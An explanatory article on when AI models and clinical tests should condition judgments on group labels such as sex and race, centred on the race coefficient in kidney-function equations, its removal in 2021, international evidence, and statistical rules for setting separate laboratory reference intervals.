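# When should an AI system condition its judgments on group membership?

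## What does it mean to condition a judgment on group membership?

Conditioning on group membership means letting a recorded category, such as a person's sex, race or age band, affect a judgment about that person. Doctors routinely do this when they diagnose anaemia. Guideline Central's *Haemoglobin Cutoffs to Define Anaemia in Individuals and Populations* lists the usual cut-offs as 130 grams of haemoglobin per litre of blood for adult men and 120 for adult women who are not pregnant, so a result of 125 counts as anaemia in a man but not in a woman. If a man and a woman both have this result and their records differ only in sex, a doctor who follows the table will start looking for the cause of his anaemia and will tell her that her blood count is fine.

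A group label is a data entry that records which group someone belongs to. When their data contain group labels, developers of AI systems must choose between a group-aware model, which takes the label as an input, and a group-blind model, which does not. Doctors and laboratory scientists have argued over the same choice for years, and they often have a direct measurement of the fact in dispute, which developers lack.

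In *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases*, Delgado, Baweja and colleagues (2021) noted that almost all American laboratories reported two estimates of kidney function, one for African Americans and one for everybody else, with each test of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Khader, Kamath and colleagues (2025) reprint the 2009 equation that guidelines then recommended in *Kidney function estimation equations*. For a 60-year-old man with 1.4 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the equation gives an estimate of 54 if his record lists him as non-Black and 63 if it lists him as Black. A value below 60 that lasts three months is enough for a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease.

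### Four roles for a label

In the kidney case, the laboratory uses the label to help estimate a fact about one man's kidneys. The estimate can be wrong, and a direct measurement would show by how much.

In the anaemia case, both patients' haemoglobin is known to be 125 grams per litre, so the doctor doesn't have to guess it. The doctor uses each patient's sex to choose the group that defines "normal", comparing the man's blood with that of healthy men and the woman's with that of healthy women. Measuring the man's haemoglobin again, even more precisely, cannot show whether this was the right comparison. To judge that, we would need to know whether men at 125 are worse off than men at 135, and whether the same is true of women.

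A group label can also change the threshold for action. Even when two patients have the same estimated risk, a clinic may set the treatment threshold at 8 per cent for one and 10 per cent for the other, perhaps because it wants to treat equal shares of both groups. Some medical imaging methods use separate thresholds. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) mentions one, FairREAD, that also feeds demographic attributes into the model, so the label affects both the model's output and the threshold applied to it.

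In the remaining role, group labels are used to audit the system and don't affect any individual judgment. An auditor runs the finished system, sorts the results by label and compares the errors. *KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, keeps 15 sensitive attributes out of the models' direct inputs and checks for differences between groups afterwards. Such an audit requires collecting the labels, which not every country allows. Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, point to laws in France and the Netherlands against collecting data on race or ethnicity, which make racial disparities harder to study.

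A hypothetical clinic shows how group membership can play some of these roles without playing others. The clinic tests older people's grip strength and offers a training course to anyone, man or woman, who squeezes less than 28 kilograms. Anna and Ben both squeeze 30, so neither gets a place. The device measures force directly, so sex plays no part in the estimate. The printed report compares each of them with healthy people of the same sex, and it marks Ben as low and Anna as average. At the end of the year, the clinic counts, separately for men and women, how many people who later fell had not been given a place on the course. The clinic therefore uses sex in the comparison and the check, but not in the estimate or the cut-off. If it then decided to offer the course to everyone marked "low", Ben would get a place and Anna would not. The comparison would now determine the cut-off, without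 any change to the software. The haemoglobin table also works this way, because its comparison groups supply the limits on which doctors act.

"Group-blind" describes only the input. It leaves open whether somebody downstream compares the output with a group norm or applies a different cut-off.

### Score, threshold and decision

A score is the number a test or model assigns to a person. A threshold is the value at which someone treats the score as high or low enough to act on, and the decision is the action that follows, such as a diagnosis, a referral or a refusal. In the kidney case, the score is the estimate, the threshold is 60, and the decision may be a diagnosis or a change of drug dose.

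Adjusting the score for group membership can select the same patients as adjusting the threshold. The 2009 equation multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159. Applying a threshold of 60 to the multiplied estimate selects the same patients as applying a threshold of about 52 (60 divided by 1.159) to the original one. But the multiplied estimate implies that the patient's kidneys filter more than the creatinine would otherwise suggest, which a measurement can refute, whereas a lower threshold is a policy and has to be justified as one. Changing the estimate also affects every later use of the number, including drug dosing and the choice of scans with contrast agents, while changing the threshold affects only one decision.

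A shared threshold can also produce different error rates across groups when the score ranks patients equally well in each group. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 models that look for findings in chest X-rays, using recorded race only to sort the results. In both hospitals they studied, no model differed significantly between race groups in how well it ranked images with a finding above images without it. But at the single threshold used for all patients, 107 of the models in one hospital differed significantly in false positives, meaning images without the finding that the model flagged. The median gap was 12 more false positives per 100 such images. In the other hospital, 54 models differed, with a median gap of 6. When one group's scores are higher overall, a common threshold flags more of its healthy members, however good the ranking. The researchers suggest examining the threshold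 for each group before retraining a model, though they did not test any remedy.

Removing group membership from a model's inputs can shift its errors between groups while barely changing its overall accuracy. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) compares models for patients on medication for opioid addiction, with and without race as an input. For gradient-boosted decision trees, a common type of model, removing race changed a measure of how well the model ranked patients only from 0.689 to 0.688. But the false positive rate fell from 57 to 47 per cent among Black patients and rose from 30 to 32 per cent among White patients. The researchers still needed data on race to measure these rates for the model that didn't use it.

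### Kidney function and reference intervals

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the rate at which the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute, scaled to a standard body surface area of 1.73 square metres. KDIGO (2024), an international body that writes kidney guidelines, calls it the best overall index of kidney function. To get a measured GFR, staff inject a substance that the kidneys remove, such as iohexol, and track how fast it leaves the blood or appears in the urine. This procedure is slow and costly, so doctors normally rely on an estimate, the eGFR, which an equation calculates from the level of a substance already in the blood.

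That substance is usually creatinine. The test is cheap (Medicare paid $5.12 for it in 2020), and Delgado and colleagues count more than 250 million a year in American laboratories. Muscle releases creatinine at a fairly steady pace and the kidneys clear it, so the level in the blood rises when filtration falls. It also rises with muscle mass and with a diet rich in meat. A bodybuilder and a frail pensioner with equally good kidneys will have different creatinine levels, and a laboratory with only the blood sample cannot tell whether a high level comes from muscle or from kidney disease.

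Equations must therefore account for how much creatinine the person produces. *Impact of Muscle Mass on the Performance of Creatinine‐Based eGFR Equations* describes them as implicitly estimating muscle mass from sex and age alone. A patient with unusually little muscle for their sex and age gets a GFR estimate that is too high. Older equations added a race coefficient, based more on observed averages than on a known mechanism. When accuracy matters more, KDIGO advises adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, then measuring GFR directly if doubt remains.

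Most laboratory results come with a reference interval. The laboratory tests a defined group of healthy people, discards the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent of results, and prints the lowest and highest remaining values beside the patient's result. Laboratories once called this the "normal range". Dustin Bunch, a clinical chemist writing for the laboratory association ADLM, explains that the name went out of use because it is unclear who counts as normal, and "biochemically normal" is a circular answer. The interval leaves out one in twenty of the healthy people tested, so a result outside it doesn't prove illness. The limits also depend on who was in the healthy group. Laboratories can set separate intervals for men and women, or for children of different ages. This is called partitioning, and they have rules for when it is worth doing.

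### How good is an estimate?

*Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) defines two figures that kidney researchers use to judge an equation. Bias is the median of measured GFR minus estimated GFR (eGFR), so a positive bias means that the estimates tend to be too low. P30 is the percentage of estimates within 30 per cent of the measured value, and a P30 of 90 or more counts as high accuracy.

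An equation can be nearly right for the typical patient and still be badly wrong for some people. For example, if five patients have measured values of 40, 50, 60, 80 and 100 and estimates of 45, 48, 50, 75 and 60, the differences (measured minus estimated) are −5, 2, 10, 5 and 40. The median difference is 5, so the bias is modest. But the last patient's estimate is 40 per cent too low, and P30 is only 80 because just four of the five estimates are within 30 per cent of the measured value.

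If the bias is 5 in one group and 1 in another, the differential bias is 4. Delgado and colleagues, writing for a task force of two American kidney organisations, held that equations should have no disproportionate bias by age, sex or race. They listed this as one of their values, separately from their evidence. The distinction is useful because data can show a differential bias, but not how much of one is tolerable or whether removing it justifies using the group label.

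Many models predict an event instead of a quantity, so there is no true value for a single person to compare with the prediction. A patient with a 10 per cent risk of diabetes either develops it or does not. But we can check whether about 10 in 100 of all patients who get a score of 10 per cent develop the disease. A model is calibrated if predicted and observed rates match in this way at every score. Calibration within groups requires the same match in each group separately. Ladin and colleagues show why the separate check matters, using a model for diabetes among 1.1 million Americans who already had raised blood sugar. The model systematically underestimated the risk of Black patients when race was not an input, but predicted and observed risks matched when race was included.

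### What the labels group together

Age is the simplest label because it follows from a birth date, changes at the same pace for everybody, and means the same in every country. Problems arise when people divide it into bands. Bunch gives the example of a child who turns ten and gets a different reference interval overnight, though the child's body has hardly changed.

A clinician usually assigns sex at birth, and for most people the recorded sex never changes. It combines information about chromosomes, hormones and typical body build, which usually go together. A laboratory that uses sex to predict muscle mass needs only the body build, for which recorded sex gives a group average.

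Race is a social category, and who assigns it varies. Ladin and colleagues call self-report the usual gold standard, but *Narratives before numbers* describes clinicians sometimes filling in the field themselves, often from a default list that differs between clinics. In the hospital records behind *Leveraging genomic diversity for discovery in an electronic health record linked biobank*, patients could choose only one race and one ethnicity from two drop-down menus. *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that American administrative databases get race wrong more often for patients who are not White, and that the official categories change. The federal government recently added "Middle Eastern or North African", for example. A model can therefore be used on patients whose label did not exist when it was trained.

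Ethnicity refers to shared culture, language and origin. *Ethnic disparities in hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* reports that it has no worldwide classification, and that in studies of pregnant women a substantial proportion found no option that described them.

Genetic ancestry concerns a person's biological forebears, and researchers infer it from DNA. *Including diverse and admixed populations in genetic epidemiology research* explains that it is better stated in proportions, such as 20 per cent African ancestry, than as membership of one group. A person's DNA stays the same for life, regardless of the race recorded on a form. In some places, race is a poor guide to ancestry. *Critical analysis of the estimated glomerular filtration rate* notes that most Brazilians have both European and African ancestry, regardless of the colour or race they declare. A coefficient that American researchers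 fitted to self-identified African Americans therefore has no obvious Brazilian counterpart.

### The question

A system may judge a person using a group label, *g*, and everything else known about that person, *x*. It conditions on group membership if, for some *x*, changing *g* alone changes the judgment, *J*(*x*, *g*). The question is then when the label should change the judgment, given everything else known about the person. This question applies to estimates, comparison groups and cut-offs, but not to a check on errors, because the check changes no judgment until somebody acts on the findings.

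Whether a group label improves a prediction depends on what *x* contains, so the answer for a given label can change. Race may help to predict creatinine production when the laboratory knows only age and sex, but help less, or not at all, once it knows the patient's muscle mass and diet. Even when a label is informative, it does not follow that somebody ought to use it. Ladin and colleagues convened 14 experts, who agreed that race is a social construct and objected in general to its use in prediction, but declined to recommend removing it everywhere. For decisions that doctor and patient make together, they held that including race may be justified when its predictive effect is statistically robust, large enough to matter clinically, and goes beyond what other ascertainable attributes provide. They did not specify how large the gain in accuracy must be, and expected it to differ across clinical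 settings.

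## Why did the kidney equation include race, and what did removing it do to accuracy?

Race entered the kidney equation through the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study, in which American researchers tested whether less protein and tighter control of blood pressure slow kidney disease. They measured the GFR of 1,628 patients, which also let them look for an equation that predicts GFR from a blood sample and a few facts about the patient.

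*A more accurate method to estimate glomerular filtration rate from serum creatinine* (1999) describes the search. The researchers ran a stepwise regression, which adds variables to an equation or drops them according to how much they improve the fit, on 1,070 of the patients and tested the result on the other 558. Six variables stayed in: creatinine, age, sex, ethnicity (Black or not), and the blood levels of urea and albumin. Among patients alike in the other five, the Black patients had a measured GFR about 18 per cent higher. Laboratories came to use a shorter version without urea and albumin, which after a recalibration in 2006 reads:

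eGFR = 175 × creatinine^−1.154 × age^−0.203 × 0.742 (if female) × 1.212 (if Black)

So the race coefficient was 1.18 in one equation and 1.21 in the other, depending on what else the equation contained.

The racial labels behind the coefficient were rough. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) reports that study staff assigned ethnicity by skin colour and that the analysis counted 87 Hispanic, 17 Asian and 23 "other" patients as White. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* (Rungkitwattanakul, Chaijamorn and colleagues, 2022) says that the investigators changed this account in 2021, stating that participants had identified their own ethnicity. The review also gives the proportion of White patients as 88 per cent, so the coefficient rested on roughly 200 Black patients.

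The investigators attributed the difference to muscle, the source of creatinine. They wrote that earlier studies had found more muscle on average in Black people than in White people, and an equation that ignores such a difference will underestimate the GFR of the more muscular group. Mohottige and colleagues object that the studies cited for this relied on convenience samples and had no validated way of measuring muscle. They add that other causes, such as diet, could have raised creatinine just as well. The MDRD researchers considered sixteen variables, including height and weight but not muscle mass. Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues describe a later test in which replacing race with height and weight did not improve the estimates. This is only weak evidence against the muscle explanation, because height and weight don't measure how much of a body is muscle.

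The difference in the data was therefore better established than its cause. An equation can predict well without a known mechanism, but without one, nobody could say in advance which other Black patients the coefficient would be right for.

### The equations of 2009 and 2021

The MDRD researchers had studied only people with kidney disease, and their equation gave estimates that were too low for people with healthier kidneys. To correct this, a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) pooled ten studies with 8,254 participants, 2,601 of them Black. It published a new equation in 2009:

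eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

Scr is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, and κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. The exponent α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. "Min" and "max" take the smaller and the larger of the two values in the brackets, so for any one patient only one of the creatinine terms differs from 1. The estimate falls as creatinine rises, and it falls more steeply above κ than below it.

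CKD-EPI had fitted the logarithm of measured GFR, so adding a constant for one group multiplied its estimated GFR by a fixed factor. The factor of 1.159 means that Black participants had a measured GFR that was on average 15.9 per cent higher than that of non-Black participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. This implies that they had about 13 per cent more creatinine in the blood at the same GFR.

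It is doubtful how well that ratio describes Black Americans in general. Most of the Black participants came from a single trial, AASK. Mohottige and colleagues point out that its participants all had high blood pressure and a GFR between 20 and 65, that none had diabetes, and that nearly half had an annual income below $15,000. In the pooled data, 17 per cent of the non-Black participants were candidates for donating a kidney, and so presumably healthy, compared with fewer than 3 per cent of the Black participants. The regression adjusts for creatinine, age and sex, but it cannot remove other differences between a trial of hypertensive patients and a group that includes many prospective donors.

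In 2021 CKD-EPI fitted the same form of regression to the same 8,254 people without the race variable. Every other number shifted slightly:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

Here α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men, and κ is unchanged.

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, which is four times κ, the 2009 equation gives 141 × 4^−1.209 × 0.9929^50 = 141 × 0.187 × 0.700 = 18.5. If his record lists him as Black, the race coefficient raises this to 21.4. The 2021 equation gives 142 × 0.189 × 0.733 = 19.7 whatever his race. American patients who are not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their GFR is 20 or lower, so under the 2009 equation this man's waiting time has begun if he is White but not if he is Black. To qualify, a Black man of his age needed a creatinine of about 3.8, compared with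 about 3.4 for a White man.

The 2021 equation puts the creatinine cutoff at just under 3.6 for both. This also means that some White patients who used to qualify no longer do. For a 50-year-old White man with a creatinine of 3.5, the estimate rises from 19.1, which qualifies, to 20.4, which does not.

For patients who fit neither racial category, the 2009 equation's result depended on which one the clerk entered. Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues imagine a 45-year-old man with a creatinine of 2.5, one Black parent and one White parent. The equation puts his GFR at 29.8 if the clerk enters "White" and at 34.5 if the clerk enters "Black". American doctors refer patients to a kidney specialist when GFR is below 30, so he would be referred only if the clerk entered "White".

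### What removal did to the errors

CKD-EPI compared the estimates with measured GFR in 12 other studies, which had 4,050 participants, 579 of them Black. The table compares three equations that use creatinine alone. A negative bias means that the estimates are too high, and the differential bias is the bias for Black participants minus the bias for non-Black participants.

| Equation | Bias, Black | Bias, non-Black | Differential bias | P30, Black | P30, non-Black |
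|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race coefficient | −3.7 | −0.5 | −3.2 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| 2009, coefficient dropped | 7.1 | −0.5 | 7.6 | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 | −3.9 | 7.6 | 87.2% | 86.5% |

The old equation was also biased between the two groups. It necessarily fitted both groups in the data CKD-EPI used to derive it, but in these new participants it overestimated the GFR of Black people by a median of 3.7. A Black patient tended to get an estimate about 3 higher than a White patient with the same measured GFR, and so to look healthier. The race coefficient adjusted estimates in the right direction but was too large. Interpolating between the first two rows gives about 1.11 as the coefficient that would have removed the difference in bias in this sample.

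By 2021 some American hospitals had stopped applying the race coefficient, so every patient got the estimate for a non-Black patient. Estimates for non-Black patients didn't change, but those for Black patients went from 3.7 too high to 7.1 too low. The refitted equation halved the underestimate for Black patients but made estimates for everyone else 3.9 too high.

Both ways of removing race left a differential bias of 7.6, more than twice the size of the old one and in the opposite direction. The equation with race had made a Black patient look healthier than a White patient with equally good kidneys, while both versions without it made the Black patient look sicker.

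### Why refitting could not close the gap

It is no accident that the second and third rows show the same differential bias. Suppose that, among people with the same creatinine, age and sex, the average measured GFR is *m* for non-Black people and *m* + *b* for Black people, and that Black people make up a share *p* of the sample. A regression without race has to give all of them one number. The number with the smallest squared error is the average of the whole sample:

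(1 − *p*) × *m* + *p* × (*m* + *b*) = *m* + *pb*

The error, measured minus estimated, is then (*m* + *b*) − (*m* + *pb*) = *b*(1 − *p*) for Black people and *m* − (*m* + *pb*) = −*bp* for non-Black people. The difference between the two errors is *b*(1 − *p*) + *bp* = *b*. The share *p* therefore determines how the error is split between the two groups but doesn't affect the gap between them.

Dropping the coefficient is equivalent to setting *p*, the Black share of the sample, to zero, so non-Black patients have no error and Black patients bear all of it. If the sample were entirely Black, non-Black patients would bear all the error. CKD-EPI checked this by reweighting its sample to vary the Black share from 0 to 100 per cent. This changed the bias in each group but not the difference in bias between them.

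The algebra is only approximate, because the real equation uses logarithms and the share of people who are Black varies with creatinine level, but it still predicts the table well. The coefficient had raised estimates for Black participants by 10.8 (the difference between −3.7 and 7.1), and 31.5 per cent of the people in the development sample were Black. Refitting should therefore have raised everybody's estimate by about 0.315 × 10.8, or 3.4. In the table, the bias fell by 3.5 among Black participants and by 3.4 among the others.

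A more diverse sample, which people often recommend for fixing a biased model, would have moved the error around in the same way. To shrink *b*, the equation needs another input that provides some of the information that race stood in for. Adding cystatin C cut the race-free equation's differential bias to 3.0.

### Why P30 hardly moved

Removing race changed P30, the usual measure of accuracy, only slightly. It rose by two percentage points for Black participants and fell by three for the others, and all six figures are between 85 and 90 per cent. For someone with a GFR of 80, an estimate counts as accurate if it is within 24 of that value, so a shift of 3 or 4 moves few people's estimates into or out of the accurate range.

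P30 rose among Black participants when CKD-EPI dropped the coefficient, although the bias nearly doubled. A likely reason is that P30 penalises overestimates more than underestimates. An estimate of 1.35 times the true value falls outside the 30 per cent range, whereas one that is too low by the same factor is only 26 per cent off and falls within it. Lowering all the estimates therefore reduces the number that miss the range by being too high. P30 is useful for judging whether an equation is good enough for one patient, but it is poor at detecting a systematic difference between groups.

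That difference matters near a threshold, where small shifts change diagnoses. CKD-EPI applied the equations to a national survey and projected that the 2021 version would raise the number of Black adults with an estimate below 60 from 2.1 million to 2.7 million and lower the number of non-Black adults below 60 from 14.8 million to 11.3 million.

The scatter between individuals is separate from the bias between groups, and larger. Yan and colleagues concluded from their meta-analysis that the errors of creatinine equations are at least as large as any difference made by including or omitting race. Whether one patient's estimate is 58 or 62 therefore means little. The race term can still do harm, because individual errors largely cancel over a million patients and a bias that differs between groups does not.

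### How the task force chose

The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology had set up their joint task force in 2020. Over ten months it identified 26 approaches to estimating GFR, with and without race, and narrowed them by consensus to five. It then assessed each of the five on six attributes:

- whether the necessary blood test was available and standardised
- how readily laboratories could implement the approach
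- how diverse the people were from whose data the equation came
- how well it performed against measured GFR
- what would follow for clinical care, for tracking disease in the population and for research
- how far it centred on patients

The National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* (2021) announced in September 2021 that the task force recommended the refitted creatinine equation. The task force called for every American laboratory to switch immediately and for wider use of cystatin C as a confirmatory test. It chose the equation because it left race out of both the calculation and the report, its development included diverse participants, any laboratory could adopt it right away, and its performance was acceptable. Four of the researchers who had refitted the equation sat on the task force.

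Agreement with measured GFR was thus one of six attributes, and it only had to be "acceptable", so the task force could reject an equation that used race even if it was more accurate. This is a defensible way to choose, but it is hard to reconcile with the task force's earlier demand for no disproportionate bias by race. In its final report, the task force said that the potential consequences of the new equation would not disproportionately affect any one group. The data support this claim if it refers to the size of the errors, since 3.6 and 3.9 are nearly the same. But if equal treatment means that two people with equally good kidneys should get equal estimates, the errors add up to a larger gap between the groups because they have opposite signs.

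Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, criticizes the decision to remove race. He argues that the original equation led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients at the same measured GFR, and that the debate ignored this. He also cites a projection that the new formula would remove a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million White and other non-Black adults. He overstates the equality of the original equation, which gave one group higher estimates at the same measured GFR in the validation data. But the difference in bias between the groups was less than half as large as with the new equation, which matters if the goal is equal estimates at equal GFR.

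Mohottige and colleagues argue that race, as a social category, is not an appropriate surrogate for creatinine, even if including it gives a better fit in one set of studies. They also stress that Black Americans develop kidney failure at two to four times the rate of White Americans, so an equation that makes their kidneys look healthier errs in a dangerous direction. The harm such an error does could justify deliberately tilting the estimate towards earlier diagnosis, but it is no reason to think the tilted estimate is more accurate.

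Part of the dispute can be tested, however. If the coefficient reflected something Black people have in common, it should work for Black people outside the United States.

### Does the coefficient hold in other countries?

In a Brazilian study, the race coefficient made the estimates worse. Rocha, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *No Race-Ethnicity Adjustment in CKD-EPI Equations Is Required*, measured the GFR of 100 kidney patients at a university hospital near Rio de Janeiro. They classed 61 of the patients by appearance as African Brazilian (27 black and 34 mixed-race). The average measured GFR in this group was 49.8. The 2009 equation gave an average of 50.4 without the coefficient and 58.4 with it. Adding the coefficient also lowered P30, the share of estimates within 30 per cent of measured GFR, from 75.4 to 67.2 per cent.

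The fall in P30 amounts to five patients, and the sample came from one hospital. But an earlier survey by the same group supports the same conclusion. Among 1,303 residents of Niterói, it found no difference in creatinine between people who called themselves white, brown or black. The survey did not measure GFR, so it was not conclusive on its own. Together, the two studies suggest that this part of Brazil had no racial difference that required a coefficient.

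European evidence falls in between. Rocha and colleagues describe a study by Flamant and others that matched 302 Black Europeans with White Europeans of the same measured GFR, age, sex and build. The Black Europeans had 8 per cent more creatinine, whereas the American coefficient implies about 13 per cent more. In the 2009 equation, an 8 per cent difference corresponds to a coefficient of about 1.10.

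A study of 494 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Ivory Coast, cited by Rocha and colleagues, found that the MDRD and 2009 equations both performed better without the race coefficient. Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues report that among healthy Congolese people, estimates with the coefficient were too high by an average of 17.9 for the MDRD equation and 14.5 for the 2009 equation. Errors of that size would hide moderate kidney disease.

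These results fit much better with the view that the coefficient captured something about the Black Americans in the original studies than with the view that it captured a trait shared by people of African descent. That something may have been their build, diet, health or how they came to take part. The "non-Black" category also works poorly in some other countries. Mohottige and colleagues list substantial bias in Japan, China, India and Pakistan, where nearly every patient falls into that category.

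English data from January 2026 are less conclusive. In *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, Lamb, Barratt and colleagues (2026) measured GFR in 1,167 adults with moderate kidney disease, of whom 60 were Black. Omitting the coefficient from the 2009 equation did not significantly reduce its accuracy in Black patients, but the 2021 equation was less accurate in Black than in White patients. Each Black patient accounts for 1.7 percentage points of the group's P30, and Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to compare ethnic groups. The lack of a significant reduction is therefore weak evidence that the coefficient was useless in England.

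Their results for the whole sample, 87 per cent of it White, are firmer and rather surprising. The 2009 equation put GFR too low by a median of 2.8, and the 2021 equation was off by only 0.4. Among non-Black Americans, the 2009 equation had been nearly unbiased and the 2021 equation had put GFR 3.9 too high. Selection may account for some of this difference, because the English researchers recruited people whose earlier estimates lay between 30 and 59, which favours people whose estimates run low. Even so, moving from one sample to another changed the bias about as much as taking race out of the equation. P30 in England was 90.2 per cent for the 2009 equation and 88.0 per cent for the 2021 equation.

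The meta-analysis by Yan and colleagues shows the same instability on a larger scale. The pooled bias for creatinine equations was small, at 2.1 in Black and 1.3 in non-Black participants, but the figure for Black participants averages results that run from 9.0 too high to 12.3 too low. It also mixes equations that include the coefficient with equations that omit it, whose opposite errors partly cancel, so we cannot use it to judge whether the coefficient helps. The spread between studies is more informative. For the 2021 creatinine equation alone, P30 among Black participants ranged from 68.7 per cent in one American study to 91.9 per cent in another, whose subjects were prospective kidney donors.

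Health authorities have not settled on one equation. In 2021, NICE, England's guideline body, withdrew its advice to adjust for Black ethnicity and asked for more research. The review *CYSTATIN C* reports that the European federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation, without a separate value for Black patients, because Black people are a smaller part of the population in Europe. *Disparities in chronic kidney disease burden estimates* notes that the Global Burden of Disease study, which compares illness across countries, also uses the 2009 equation as its reference.

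European laboratories have in effect set the derivation's *p* to zero. Their estimates stay as accurate as before for the majority, and any gap between the groups becomes error in Black patients' estimates alone. If Flamant's matched patients are typical, Black patients' estimates are about 9 per cent too low. The man of 50 with a creatinine of 3.6 now gets an estimate of 19.7 from an American laboratory that follows the task force and 18.5 from a European one that follows the federation, and neither asks about his race.

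## When does laboratory medicine set separate reference intervals for different groups?

Researchers could check the kidney equations against measured GFR, but they can't check a reference interval this way, because it only describes how results vary among healthy people. If results run higher in healthy men than in healthy women, a single interval for everyone and separate intervals for each sex are both accurate descriptions. Laboratories choose between them using rules about how large the difference must be, whom to count, and how many people to test.

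### Why a significant difference is not enough

In *On dividing reference data into subgroups to produce separate reference ranges*, Harris and Boyd (1990) showed why it is a poor rule to set separate intervals whenever two groups' averages differ by more than chance can explain.

Take 1,000 healthy women and 1,000 healthy men whose results follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, is 1 in both groups, and the men's mean is 0.25 higher. Statisticians test such a gap by dividing it by its own uncertainty:

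z = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here *s* is a group's SD and *n* is the number of people in it. In the example, z = 0.25 / √(1/1000 + 1/1000) = 5.6. If the sexes did not differ, a z that large would occur by chance less than once in ten million studies, so the gap is almost certainly real. But splitting achieves very little, because nearly all the variation is within each sex. Pooling two groups of equal size adds a quarter of the squared gap to the variance, which makes the pooled SD √(1 + 0.25²/4) = 1.008, so separate intervals would be less than 1 per cent narrower than the common one. Even with a gap of a full SD, separate intervals would be only 11 per cent narrower.

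With enough volunteers, any true difference becomes significant, because z grows with the square root of the sample size. Harris and Boyd therefore made the critical value grow at the same pace:

z* = 3 × √(n̄ / 120)

where n̄ is the average number of people per group. With 120 people in each group, z must exceed 3 before the laboratory splits. With 480 it must exceed 6, and with 1,000 it must exceed 8.7, so the men and women in the example would share an interval.

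For two groups of size *n* with equal spread, z equals the gap between their means in SDs times √(*n*/2). Setting this equal to z* makes *n* cancel, which leaves a fixed critical gap of 3 × √(2/120), or 0.387 SD. Ichihara and Boyd (2010), in *An appraisal of statistical procedures used in derivation of reference intervals*, give this figure and add that Harris and Boyd later suggested a factor of 5 in place of 3, which raises the critical gap to 0.645 SD. Under the rule, groups also get separate intervals if the larger SD is more than 1.5 times the smaller, even when their means agree.

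Harris and Boyd based the case for separate intervals on physiology as well as statistics. They argued that where there is a clear physiological basis for telling two groups apart, separate intervals may be necessary to cut off the intended share of high and low results in each. Their simulations showed that common limits can cut off the wrong share even when splitting barely reduces the variation between people.

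### Counting the people outside the limits

A reference interval shared by two groups is set so that 2.5 per cent of healthy people exceed its upper limit. If one group's results run higher, more than 2.5 per cent of its healthy members will exceed the limit, and fewer than 2.5 per cent of the other group's will.

Lahti objected in *Partitioning biochemical reference data into subgroups* (2004) that comparing means can miss differences between groups' reference limits. Groups can also share a limit despite having different means. Suppose that two equally large groups both average 100, with an SD of 10 in one and 14 in the other. The z statistic is 0 and the ratio of the SDs is 1.4, so neither part of the Harris–Boyd rule calls for a split. But the common upper limit is about 124, and 4.2 per cent of the more variable group exceed it, compared with 0.8 per cent of the other. A healthy member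 of the more variable group is therefore about five times as likely to get a result marked "high".

Lahti and colleagues had already proposed counting these people directly, in *Objective Criteria for Partitioning Gaussian-distributed Reference Values into Subgroups* (2002). The laboratory calculates the common limits and finds the percentage of each group that lies outside each limit. The groups should have separate intervals if any of these percentages reaches 4.1%, and they can share one if none exceeds 3.2%. If the highest percentage falls in between, the laboratory has to decide on non-statistical grounds.

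When the groups are equally large, their two percentages must average 2.5, so the ceiling of 4.1 per cent in one group implies a floor of 0.9 per cent in the other, and the ceiling of 3.2 per cent implies a floor of 1.8. The floor matters more than the ceiling to patients who are ill. If only 0.9 per cent of a group's healthy members exceed the limit, the limit is high relative to that group's usual values, and a diseased member's result must rise further before anyone notices it.

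The percentages are a convention. Lahti and colleagues took them from the standards for laboratories that share one reference interval across a region, where each laboratory's instruments may read slightly high or low. They treated a difference between groups as tolerable if the same difference would be tolerable between two laboratories. They also noted that the method works just as well with other percentages, if the profession wants to change them.

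### Three gaps, and what the rules make of them

Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed results with an SD of 1, and their means lie a distance *d* apart. If *U* is the height of the common upper limit above the midpoint between the two means, it must satisfy

Q(U + d/2) + Q(U − d/2) = 0.05

where Q(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than *x* SDs above its mean. The first term is the share of the lower group above the limit and the second the share of the higher group. They add up to 5 per cent because they average 2.5. For gaps of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 SD, *U* is 1.98, 2.02 and 2.18.

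| Gap between means | Lower group above limit | Higher group above limit | Harris and Boyd, factor 3 | Harris and Boyd, factor 5 | Lahti |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 SD | 1.8% | 3.2% | common | common | common, just |
| 0.5 SD | 1.2% | 3.8% | separate | common | marginal |
| 1 SD | 0.4% | 4.6% | separate | separate | separate |

The percentages at the lower limit are the same, but with the groups swapped. The higher group's share in the top row is 3.21 per cent before rounding, so even this gap would be marginal on a strict reading of Lahti's rule.

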